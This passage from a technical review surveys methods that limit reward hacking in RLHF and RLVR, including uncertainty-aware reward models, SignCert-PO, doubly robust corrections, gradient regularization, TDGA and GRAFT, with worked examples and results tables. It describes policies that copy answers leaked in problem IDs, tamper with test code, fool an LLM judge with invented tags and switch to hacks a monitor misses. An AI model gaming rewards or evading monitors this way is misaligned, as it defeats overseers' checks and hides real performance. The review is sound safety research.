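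Ensembles also miss errors that their members share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2024) found that policies still exploit a misleading feature when every reward model in the ensemble rewards it. If all the models give C a score of 3, the disagreement penalty is zero. This can easily happen when developers train every member on the same comparisons, few of which include anything like C. The worst-case rule can do worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

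Later methods estimate uncertainty from a single reward model, and some of them use it to adjust the advantages instead of the scores.

### Learning a spread from comparisons

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, give the reward model (PURM) two outputs for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes an average of the Bradley-Terry probability over both distributions:

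P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = E[σ(z)], with z normal, mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂²,

where σ(z) is the sigmoid function. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded choices, using random draws of z, and needs no extra labels.

The standard deviations can be learned because noise affects right and wrong predictions differently. If the model scores the response that the person chose 2 points above the other, it gives that choice a probability of 88%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to this gap lowers the probability to 78%. If the model has the order wrong, so that the gap is −2, the same noise raises the probability of the person's choice from 12% to 22%. Training raises the probability of the choices people made, so it narrows the distributions for pairs that the model orders correctly and widens them for pairs that it gets wrong.

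During reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues penalize a response by how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of earlier responses, rather than by its standard deviation σ directly. They measure overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and near 0 for well-separated ones. The uncertainty u is the average overlap with up to a million stored responses, and the score becomes μ − λ·u, where μ is the mean reward and λ = 10.

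Worryingly, this measure can penalize an unusually high score less than an ordinary one. Suppose the stored responses all have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A new response with the same mean and standard deviation has an overlap of 1 and loses 10 points, while one with mean 5 and standard deviation 1 has an overlap of 0.14 and loses only 1.4. If the reward model gave the high-scoring response a standard deviation of 4, its overlap would rise to 0.54 and it would lose 5.4 points.

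In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the overlap nevertheless worked better as a penalty than σ. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on four preference datasets, then used them to train Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, with PPO on prompts from the HH-RLHF dialogue dataset. GPT-4o-mini judged how often the policy's responses beat GPT-4o's.

| Reward used in training | Highest win rate | Step at which it occurred |
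|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 14.6% | – |
| Ordinary reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, worst case | 50.3% | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the decline by about 250 steps but barely changed peak performance. PURM raised the peak by more than 5 points, but performance still declined afterward. The result depends on the penalty weight λ. With no penalty, the policy did about as well as with an ordinary reward model, and at λ = 50 it failed to learn a stable strategy. The table gives one figure per method without a range, so the differences of at most 3.3 points between the ensembles may be noise.

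Sun and colleagues also tested whether PURM's uncertainty rises for the right reasons. When they reversed the labels of a growing share of the training pairs, the uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed. It then fell, as it should, because the labels were becoming consistent again. The uncertainty was also higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary chat. Disagreement among the ensemble's members stayed about the same across these kinds of text, which fits the finding that members share errors.

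### Prediction intervals inside GRPO

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose UARM, which reduces the advantages of responses whose reward scores are uncertain. It measures this uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set prediction intervals that contain the true value at a chosen rate. UARM needs numerical ratings instead of comparisons.

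The reward model learns to predict quantiles of the rating, such as the values that 10%, 20% and 30% of ratings would fall below. For the quantile at level q, an underestimate adds q times its size to the training loss, and an overestimate adds 1 − q times its size. At q = 0.9, an underestimate therefore adds nine times as much loss as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction up towards the value that 90% of ratings would fall below. The middle quantile serves as the score.

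Developers then calibrate the intervals on held-out examples. For each example, they find the smallest number of adjacent gaps between quantiles for which the narrowest stretch of that many gaps contains the actual rating. They then choose the smallest number that is enough for at least 90% of the examples, with a small adjustment for how many examples there are. The interval for a new response is its narrowest stretch of that many gaps. The 90% guarantee requires the new response to come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, a condition that training the policy is likely to violate, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge.

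During GRPO, UARM converts the width of each interval into a noise variance n_i. Subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores leaves an estimate s² of the real differences between responses. With r̄ as the group's mean score, the advantage is

Ã_i = [s²/(s² + n_i)]·(r_i − r̄)/s.

The factor in square brackets is close to 1 for a precise score and close to 0 for a very uncertain one.

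This reduces the advantage of an overrated response but doesn't undo the harm it does to the others. In the group containing A twice, B once and C once, with a noise variance of 4 for C and none for the rest, ordinary GRPO gives C an advantage of 1.61 and each A −0.23. UARM lowers C's advantage to 0.18. But C's inflated score still counts fully towards the group mean, so A stays below the mean, and the smaller s makes A's advantage more negative, at −0.58. The same thing would happen in the paper's illustration, where a spurious score of 20 raises the group mean to 9 and a helpful answer with a score of 8 falls below it. The conversion from width to variance is also doubtful. A 90% interval of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, but the formula divides the width by 1.645, which overstates the variance fourfold.

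Pan and colleagues report only offline tests, on ratings of helpfulness, overall quality and severity of harm. They measured how well UARM and 12 other uncertainty methods each predicted ratings for the half of the test examples that the method was most certain about. UARM explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variance in these ratings on the three datasets, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best competitor on each. Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they report no policy trained with it and leave such tests to future work.

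### How easily an advantage changes sign

Ono and colleagues regard wrong advantage signs as a frequent cause of reward hacking, so they ask how much the reward model would have to change to reverse each sign. Their method, SignCert-PO, needs neither a second reward model nor the original comparisons.

Most reward models compute the score as w·h(x,y) + b, where h is a list of features from the network's last layer and w is a list of weights. Let h̄ be the average features of a group of responses to one prompt. The advantage of response j in Dr.GRPO is then

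A_j = w·(h_j − h̄).

If the weights change by a vector of length ε, the advantage changes by at most ε·‖h_j − h̄‖. The smallest change that can reverse the sign therefore has length

Δ_j = |A_j|/‖h_j − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO assumes the worst change of length ε for each response separately, which multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j. Here Δ_j is the length at which the worst change would reduce the advantage to zero. Responses with a large Δ_j keep most of their advantage. When Δ_j is below ε, the factor is negative, so the method reverses the update. Ono and colleagues set ε in each batch so that a fixed share of the responses, for instance 40%, have their updates reversed.

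For the group of four, suppose the reward model uses two features, quality and the number of apologies. Response A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−1, 4). The correct weights are (1, 0), but the reward model has learned (1, 1), which reproduces the scores of 1, 0 and 3.

| Advantages | Each A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| Learned weights | −0.25 | −1.25 | +1.75 |
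| Learned weights, SignCert-PO with ε = 0.5 | +0.38 | −0.73 | +0.13 |
| Correct weights, SignCert-PO with ε = 0.5 | +0.13 | +0.27 | +0.38 |

With the flawed weights, the method restores the right sign for A and removes most of C's advantage, but with the correct weights it does harm, and the update favours C most. A sign that is easy to reverse may still be right, so the method helps only if such signs are wrong much more often than others. Ono and colleagues found that the sign matched the gold model's more often for responses with larger Δ_j.

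The experiments used policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters, trained on summarization and on AlpacaFarm's general instructions. The evaluation measured how often a gold model preferred the policy's responses to human-written reference responses. The baselines included UWO with three small reward models; BSPO, which regularizes the reward model during its own training; and AdvPO, which trains the policy against a pessimistic reward based on the reward model's last layer and training data.

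| Win rate (%) | Summarization, Pythia 1B | Summarization, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | Summarization, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
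| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. Its lead was large for the 1-billion-parameter policy and for the smaller policy on AlpacaFarm, but within the variation between random seeds in the two settings with 3-billion-parameter policies. The ensemble did worse than plain Dr.GRPO on all four summarization tasks. Ono and colleagues kept its members small so that their combined size matched the other methods' reward models, but larger members did not help the 1-billion-parameter policy.

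On summarization with the 1-billion-parameter policy, SignCert-PO's gold reward at the end of training was higher than the peak Dr.GRPO reached during training, so the gain does not come merely from stopping sooner. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses also stayed near 60% instead of falling towards 50%. The benefit shrank as the reward model was trained on more comparisons. Reducing the KL weight to 0.001 made the gold reward collapse with or without SignCert-PO, so the method does not replace the KL penalty. The method's extra computation took almost no time.

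Ono and colleagues tuned every method by its win rate under the gold model, then used the same model to measure the results. Developers who have only the proxy reward could not tune this way and might see smaller gains.

### Correcting a prediction with observed choices

All these methods reduce the influence of a doubtful score without checking whether it is wrong. The recorded comparisons contain some evidence of whether it is, and developers can use that evidence to correct the reward model's predictions.

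*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adapts a correction from medical statistics. Researchers who estimate a treatment's effect from patient records can model the outcome or model which patients received the treatment. A doubly robust estimator combines both models and converges to the right answer if either is correct. In RLHF, the preference model corresponds to the outcome model. The reference policy corresponds to the treatment model because it determines which responses are compared.

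The quantity to estimate is the probability that a response from the policy π beats one from the reference policy. Let ĝ(y,y′) be the predicted probability that people prefer y to y′, and G(y′) its average when y comes from π. Let w(y) = π(y)/π̂_ref(y), where π̂_ref is the developer's version of the reference policy. For a comparison of y₁ and y₂, z is 1 if the person chose y₁ and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average over all comparisons of

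½·[G(y₁) + G(y₂)] + ½·[w(y₁) − w(y₂)]·[z − ĝ(y₁,y₂)].

The first half is the preference model's prediction, and the second half corrects it using the residual z − ĝ, the difference between what the person chose and what the model predicted. The weights are needed because the comparisons contain responses from the reference policy, while the estimate is for π.

If the preference model is right, the residuals average to zero and the weights do not matter. If the reference policy is right instead, the weighted residuals on average exactly cancel the error in the first half. When both are somewhat wrong, the bias depends on the product of the two errors. For example, if the preference model is off by 0.2 and the weights are off by 10%, the bias is about 0.02.

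The correction can be large. In the running example, the policy that is optimal for the flawed reward model at β = 0.5 produces C 46% of the time. The reward model predicts that this policy's responses beat the reference policy's 72% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. When the reference policy is known, the correction averages −0.33 and closes the gap.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this behaviour on generated film reviews, using an automatic sentiment classifier to choose between them. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with an untuned model, or both. The estimate improved with more data as long as one of the two was right. When both were wrong, it hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons.

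DRPO trains a policy to maximize the estimate minus a KL penalty. On summarization, GPT-4o preferred DRPO's responses to those of seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons, and DRPO also beat PPO and DPO. On HH, a dataset of dialogues, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat PPO 57% of the time but matched DPO. A version with a more flexible preference model did best on HH's own prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it beat the starting model 84.8% of the time, while Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels, did so 90.9% of the time.

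These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the correction, because the main ones don't include a run with the bounded objective and no correction. Without the correction, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry model would maximize the predicted probability of beating a reference response, which is the centred sigmoid from the previous section. Its advantage over PPO could therefore come partly from bounding the reward. Unlike the gold-model experiments, the main comparisons also don't track the proxy reward against an independent measure during training.

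### Correcting the reward model's training

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, correct the loss used to fit the reward model instead. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), needs an auxiliary preference model, which developers train beforehand and which can be more flexible than the Bradley-Terry model. The corrected loss is

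L_human(recorded pairs) − L_aux(recorded pairs) + L_aux(new pairs).

L_human is the ordinary loss with people's choices as labels, and L_aux is the same loss with the auxiliary model's predicted probabilities as labels. The new pairs are sampled from the reference policy. If the reference policy is right, the last two terms cancel on average, so they add no bias. They reduce the variance because developers can generate any number of new pairs without asking people to judge them.

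VRPO is doubly robust only when the reward model can represent people's preferences correctly. If it cannot, ordinary fitting and VRPO converge to the same imperfect reward model as the data grow, but VRPO's estimate varies less around it. VRPO therefore reduces errors from having few comparisons, but not errors from using a reward model that cannot represent those preferences. It can also do little for a response like C, because the new pairs come from the reference policy too.

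The main experiments apply VRPO to DPO, where the policy itself serves as the reward model. On HH, with GPT as the judge, VRPO's responses beat DPO's in 78% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. VRPO beat Dr. DPO, the strongest baseline, in 53% to 64%. Ye and colleagues based VRPO on a version of DPO with a different loss function, and VRPO beat that version 81% to 84% of the time, so the loss function does not explain the gain. On AlpacaEval 2.0, VRPO beat the starting model 93.8% of the time. The gains on summarization were smaller, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a reference policy that differed from the one that generated the recorded responses.

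### How a correction differs from a cut

A cut stops information from flowing back to the reward model but does not stop the reward model's errors from reaching the policy. If a predicted preference is off by 0.2, the policy's objective is off by a similar amount. The doubly robust estimator still lets the reward model influence the policy, but it also includes the recorded choices in the policy's objective. A small error in the preference model then has no first-order effect. It matters only in combination with an error in the reference policy, which developers know exactly if they sampled the responses from their own model.

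Statisticians call an estimate with this insensitivity orthogonal. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies the idea to a different weak point, the assumption that the Bradley-Terry curve correctly converts reward differences into preference probabilities. For each candidate policy, one of the paper's methods computes the reward differences that the policy implies, as DPO does, and estimates the curve from the recorded choices. It then searches for the policy that makes those choices most probable. An error in the estimated curve affects the result only through its square, so halving the error reduces its effect to a quarter.

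A developer who only lowers unreliable scores can discard the comparisons once the reward model is frozen, but this protection needs them to compute residuals. The guarantee for the doubly robust estimator also assumes that the preference model and the reference policy are estimated from data separate from the comparisons used for the correction, which developers can arrange by splitting their dataset.

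### When the weights become unstable

The correction uses the weights w(y) = π(y)/π̂_ref(y), and its guarantees assume that these weights are bounded. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the weight is exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), so it can grow very quickly as β falls. In the running example, C's weight is 9 at β = 1 and 46 at β = 0.5. A single comparison in which someone prefers A to C then contributes about −19.2 to the average, although the quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.08. With 100, there is a 14% chance that C is never compared with another response, in which case the estimate stays near the mistaken 72%.

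Long responses make this worse, because the weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens. If the policy makes each of 200 tokens just 5% more likely, the weight is about 17,000. A response that the reference policy generates once in a million samples has only a 2% chance of appearing in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons. If it doesn't appear, there is no residual to correct the reward model's prediction, and the estimate doesn't show that one is missing.

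Xu and colleagues clip very large weights to stabilize training, which brings back part of the bias. Limiting C's weight to 10 would leave the estimated win rate at 65%, when the true rate is 40%. The correction therefore works best while the policy is close to the reference policy, before it moves towards the rare responses that the reward model scores least reliably. New comparisons on the current policy's outputs would bring the weights back towards 1.

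## Restricting which parts of the policy the reward can change

Three methods from 2026 restrict how the policy's parameters respond to the reward, whereas bounds, uncertainty penalties and doubly robust corrections change what training maximizes, and SignCert-PO changes the advantages. Gradient regularization penalizes sharp peaks in the expected reward. Trusted-direction projection allows updates only in directions learned from clean data. Gradient routing confines suspect updates to parameters that developers later delete. Only the gradient regularization paper tests its method with a learned reward model.

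### Penalizing a steep reward

Ackermann and colleagues would ideally raise the policy's score while keeping the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss low on the policy's own responses. Measuring that loss would require new human comparisons throughout training, so they penalize the size of the policy gradient instead. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and J(θ) for the expected proxy reward, training maximizes

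J(θ) − (γ/2)·‖∇J(θ)‖².

When the gradient is small, small changes to the parameters hardly affect the expected score. The penalty therefore favours flat regions over sharp peaks.

The link between flatness and accuracy depends on an assumption that similar responses deserve similar rewards. Suppose two similar responses have true rewards that differ by at most 0.5, but the reward model's scores differ by more than 3. People would prefer the better one at most 62% of the time, while the reward model predicts over 95%, so it must be wrong about this pair. If such pairs make up a share p of those the policy produces, the Bradley-Terry loss exceeds its minimum by at least

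2·(σ(3) − σ(0.5))²·p ≈ 0.22p.

Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper limit on how common such pairs can be, and this limit falls as the maximum gets flatter. They model responses as points in a continuous space, normally distributed around the policy's average response, and assume that the proxy reward varies smoothly. Text has no obvious measure of distance between responses, though they suggest that the policy's internal activations could supply one. A sharp difference between similar responses proves an error, but a reward model can also overrate a whole region of responses without any sharp differences inside it.

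Computing the penalty's gradient exactly would require second derivatives. Ackermann and colleagues estimate it by calculating the policy gradient twice. They compute g at the current parameters, take a small step against it to θ − εg, where the expected score is slightly lower, and compute a second gradient g′ there from the same sampled responses. The update then follows

g + (γ/ε)·(g′ − g).

In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε are both 0.001, so the first gradient cancels and the update follows g′. This is almost the same as sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an older method that fixes the length of the trial step. The extra computation is small. In one experiment, the policy update went from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

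### A barrier between A and C

The running example shows that the penalty can be equally low for a good policy and a bad one when the bad response isn't similar to the good one. If the policy chooses only between A and C, with one adjustable logit for each, and C makes up a share c of outputs, the expected proxy reward is 1 + 2c and the squared gradient norm is 8c²(1 − c)². The norm is zero when the policy always produces A, rises as it mixes the two, and returns to zero when it always produces C. The true reward is 1 for always producing A and −1 for always producing C.

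The penalty therefore makes it costly to move from A to C. With γ = 4, a policy that starts with 1% C stops when C reaches about 8%, where the true reward is 0.84. With γ below about 2.6, nothing stops the change, and C takes over. Even at γ = 4, a policy that somehow got past 37% C would continue all the way. (These values of γ do not carry over to real networks, whose parameters have a different scale.)

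The same barrier would stop the policy from learning C if C were an excellent response that deserved its score of 3. Gradient regularization doesn't require clean data or a detector, but it cannot distinguish a steep rise in true reward from a steep rise caused by reward-model error.

### Resetting the KL reference

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the KL penalty's reference policy with a recent copy of the policy in training and restarts the optimizer. It does this because the KL term had come to dominate the loss, making the policy's updates smaller and smaller.

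Ackermann and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to ordinary stochastic gradient descent's mild tendency towards flat regions, which mostly appears late in training. They therefore keep training after the reward levels off before resetting the reference. On a summarization task with a gold reward model, the gradient norm rose sharply after each reset and then fell. As it fell, so did the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses and the policy's sensitivity to random changes in its parameters. Each reset thus began from a policy on which the reward model was more accurate.

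The closed form for the optimal policy gives no reason to expect this benefit. If training reaches the optimum in each of k rounds, the result is

π_k ∝ π_ref·exp(k·r/β),

which is the optimal policy for a single round with the weaker penalty β/k. In the running example, three rounds at β = 1.5, the best single value, would lead to the policy for β = 0.5, in which C makes up 46% of outputs.

Resets worked better in actual training than this formula suggests. Ackermann and colleagues compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. Under the formula, the two should match after five rounds. The proxy rewards were similar by then, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. The table gives the share of responses that the gold model preferred to reference summaries.

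| Training method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Dr.GRPO with fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Dr.GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Lowering β on a schedule that matched the resets also helped, but less than the resets did. A weaker penalty therefore can't be the full explanation, though this doesn't establish that flatness is the cause. Ackermann and colleagues mention another possibility, that each new reference keeps the policy near the good region it has just found. Resets also take many more training steps, and longer intervals between them worked better.

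### Results in RLHF and with checkable answers

The main RLHF test of explicit gradient regularization used AlpacaFarm's general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the comparisons for the reward model and judged how often the final policy beat a reference response. All runs used early stopping.

| Regularization | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
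| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The lead over the KL penalty is under two points for the smaller models. It held when the researchers repeated the whole process twice for the 1.5B model, including training the reward model, although resets did best with the most accurate reward model. The evidence is weaker on summarization. In a single-seed test of implementation choices with Pythia 1B, the best win rate with gradient regularization was 58.4%, below the 62.2% that the tuned KL penalty reached on the same task. The two experiments may have differed in training length, so this comparison is only tentative evidence.

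For a 0.5B policy trained on summarization, strong gradient regularization lowered the reward model's loss on the policy's responses below its initial value, which neither the KL penalty nor resets did. This result most clearly supports the claimed link in actual RLHF.

The same paper tests reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reward combined correctness and formatting. A 1.5B policy reached an accuracy of 72.9% without regularization, 72.4% with a KL penalty and 75.7% with gradient regularization, though the policy trained with gradient regularization followed the required format slightly less well. When another 1.5B language model replaced the program as judge of correctness, the unregularized policy's accuracy fell to 1.9%, because it had learned to get high scores from the judge by adding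 superfluous brackets and invented tags. Accuracy was 55.5% with the KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. The researchers did not tune the strength of either method for these tasks.

With a 0.5B policy and the same judge, the gradient norm rose just as reward hacking began. Developers can measure the norm without knowing the true reward, so they could use a rise to detect hacking. Ackermann and colleagues warn that this would fail if the policy reached its exploit without crossing a steep region.

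Flatness may also help by making probability concentrate more slowly on a few responses. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, apply SAM to mathematical problems with correct programmatic rewards. They derive a term in the update that, under their assumptions, opposes the growing gap between common and rare correct answers. In their experiments, SAM raised the chance that at least one of 256 attempts was right, while single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same. These rewards leave little to hack, so the results concern diversity, but slower concentration would also delay a response like C from gaining most of the probability.

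### Keeping updates in trusted directions

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the direction of updates. They describe their work as a preliminary study.

Let ΔW be the change that training has made to one of the policy's weight matrices. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum,

ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

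with the strengths s₁, s₂ and so on in decreasing order. Each vᵢ picks out a pattern in the layer's input, and uᵢ is the direction in which that pattern changes the output. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the first term alone accounts for almost all the gain in reasoning from reinforcement learning, and that it changes roughly linearly during training. To test such a claim, *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) explains, researchers rescale the first term to the size of the full update and add it to the original model.

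Deng and colleagues compared a run that hacked its reward with a clean one. In the clean run, the leading output directions at steps 20 and 80 had an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. In the hacking run, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity fell below 0.1 in some layers. This does not establish that only hacking changes the leading direction, since learning a legitimate new skill might also rotate it.

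Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA), begins with a few steps of supervised training on clean data. Developers decompose the resulting change to each weight matrix and keep its K strongest output directions as the columns of a matrix U. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient G with

G∥ = UΛUᵀG,

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of weights sᵢ/(s₁ + … + s_K). For example, suppose K = 2, with strengths 3 and 1. A gradient with components of 4 and 4 along the two trusted directions and 10 along a third becomes 3, 1 and 0. The method removes the third component completely, however large it is, and also shrinks the weaker trusted one. Changes in which inputs trigger an output remain unrestricted.

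The experiment gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct mathematical problems with a planted loophole from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), in which the problem's ID number reveals the answer. A policy that copies the ID gets full reward without doing any mathematics. Evaluation without the loophole measured the true reward.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within 50 steps, mostly by copying. With K = 1, it did not reach that level within 400 steps. With K = 5 or 10, it did not start hacking until about step 200.

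| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| TDGA, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| TDGA, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| TDGA, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The batch settings imply about 95 steps per pass, so the table ends at around step 190, just before the protection at K = 5 and K = 10 ran out. Its results for those settings therefore show a long delay rather than permanent protection.

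Gradient regularization and SAM only slowed the collapse, likely because a policy that always copies the ID always gets full reward and so is at a flat maximum, like the policy that always produces C. Ackermann and colleagues had said they knew of no example of this kind of failure. Deng and colleagues do not test this explanation, and a stronger penalty might have done better.

The projection may also work partly by slowing all changes to the policy. In a matrix with 2,000 outputs, K = 10 discards 1,990 output directions. Deng and colleagues did not compare their trusted directions with random ones, or with a lower learning rate. With K = 5 and 10, the true reward peaked at least as high as with SAM, which suggests that slower learning is not the whole explanation, but the clean warm-up could have contributed to those peaks.

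TDGA requires clean examples that cover what the policy should learn, because it blocks any improvement outside the chosen directions. A larger K allows more learning but also leaves more room for shortcuts. In RLHF, the demonstrations used to train the reference policy could supply the clean updates. The reward model could then influence the policy only in directions derived from trusted data, whereas the KL penalty weakens its influence everywhere. This use is an extrapolation, because the planted loophole is a single, consistent shortcut unrelated to mathematics. A learned reward model may overrate length or politeness, which good demonstrations also contain. In that case, the trusted directions would include the changes that lead to hacking.

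### Routing suspect updates into removable parameters

If developers can recognize some of the bad behaviour, they can let the policy learn it in a part of the network that they later delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the underlying technique, which masks gradients so that chosen training examples update only chosen parameters. The masks are stop-gradients applied inside the policy instead of between the policy and the reward model.

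Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapt gradient routing to reinforcement learning in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original language model and adds two small sets of neurons to every layer, the RETAIN adapter and the FORGET adapter. Together, the adapters add about 0.7% to the size of an 8-billion-parameter model.

The policy generates responses with both the RETAIN and FORGET adapters switched on, and a monitor flags some of the responses it classifies as hacks. Unflagged responses update both adapters, while flagged ones update only the FORGET adapter, with twice the usual weight. Developers also train the RETAIN adapter alone on separate "anchor" tasks, preferably tasks the policy cannot hack, so that it still works without the FORGET adapter, which they remove when training ends.

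Doubling the weight keeps the total push towards a flagged hack about the same as towards an unflagged one. Without the doubling, training would favour hacks that the monitor misses. An ordinary penalty on flagged responses has this effect, and the uncertainty penalties in the previous section could have a similar one, by favouring overrated responses that the uncertainty estimate misses.

GRAFT leaves flagged responses out of the baseline. Suppose the monitor flags C in the group containing A twice, B once and C once. The baseline is then 0.67, the average score of the other three responses. Before the usual division by the standard deviation, each A has an advantage of +0.33, B has −0.67 and C has +2.33. A and B update both adapters with the correct signs, while C's large advantage affects only the FORGET adapter. If the monitor misses C, A's advantage is −0.25 again and C's inflated advantage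 affects both adapters.

### Tests of GRAFT

The main experiment used Countdown-Code, in which the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target and return both its solution and the code that tests it. The policy can therefore get full reward by tampering with the test. Ward and colleagues started from a version of Qwen3-8B that already hacked on 4.7% of prompts, and used a monitor that always caught one kind of hack but never caught any others.

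With no countermeasure, the policy hacked on most prompts. Penalizing flagged responses eliminated the kind of hack that the monitor could detect, but the policy switched to another kind on about 26% of prompts. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With GRAFT, the policy hacked on up to 38% of prompts while both adapters were on. Removing the FORGET adapter reduced this to 1.6%, and the policy solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model when tested on a version of the task that could not be hacked. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on every response and then removed one, the policy still hacked on about 22% of prompts, so the lower rate depended on the routing.

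The advantage depended on the task. Inoculation prompting involves telling the policy during training that hacking is wanted or acceptable, and then removing the instruction. It did equally well in a variant where only half the prompts could be hacked.

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, on six simple tasks. In one, the policy answered questions about everyday objects and earned extra reward for adding words such as "indeed", only some of which the monitor flagged. GRAFT reduced hacking more than the other methods in all six tasks, including hacks the monitor could not detect. It often helped even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could detect. However, the anchor training in these experiments used the same tasks with a penalty on flagged responses, so some of the monitor's flags did affect the rewards used to train the RETAIN adapter.

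Training also failed on some of the small tasks. Without anchor training, performance fell to nearly zero on two tasks and below the starting model on a third. In an addition task, the trained policy hacked about 60% of the time when the hacks the monitor could detect were swapped with those it couldn't. In a harder version of a sorting task, the policy hacked on every prompt, so it never produced a sorted list that training could reinforce.

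In a variant without reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts contained hacks, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those hacks. On 99 new tasks, with a prompt that encouraged hacking, GRAFT's model never hacked. The model before fine-tuning and one trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked on about 30% of tasks, and the version without routing hacked on about 80%. Without the encouraging prompt, most methods hacked on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT. Each result comes from a single training run.

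### Why missed hacks also disappear

Unflagged hacks also update the RETAIN adapter, so GRAFT's success needs an explanation. In Countdown-Code, the policy had already learned a detectable hack that earned full reward, so it had little to gain by exploring others. This cannot explain the fine-tuning result, because the training examples there were fixed. Ward and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, though they consider their evidence for both limited. The FORGET adapter may already make unflagged hacks likely, which leaves the RETAIN adapter less to learn from them, or it may absorb most of each update because it already represents hacking. Removing the FORGET adapter will not remove the hacks that the monitor misses if what the adapter learns does not extend to them.

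Deleting an adapter also removes some useful learning. Unflagged good responses train both adapters, so part of what the policy learns from them may be stored in the one that developers delete. Flagged responses don't train the RETAIN adapter, even when they contain correct answers. GRAFT often performed worse on the intended task than a reward penalty did.

None of these experiments used a learned reward model, and Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors for which penalties were known to fail. The results support using GRAFT where a hack is recognizable and separate from the task, even if the monitor misses many cases. In RLHF, an uncertainty estimate could replace the monitor, but this is also an extrapolation. If a reward model slightly overrates longer answers at every length, the error affects almost every response, so there may be no separate group of hacks to route.

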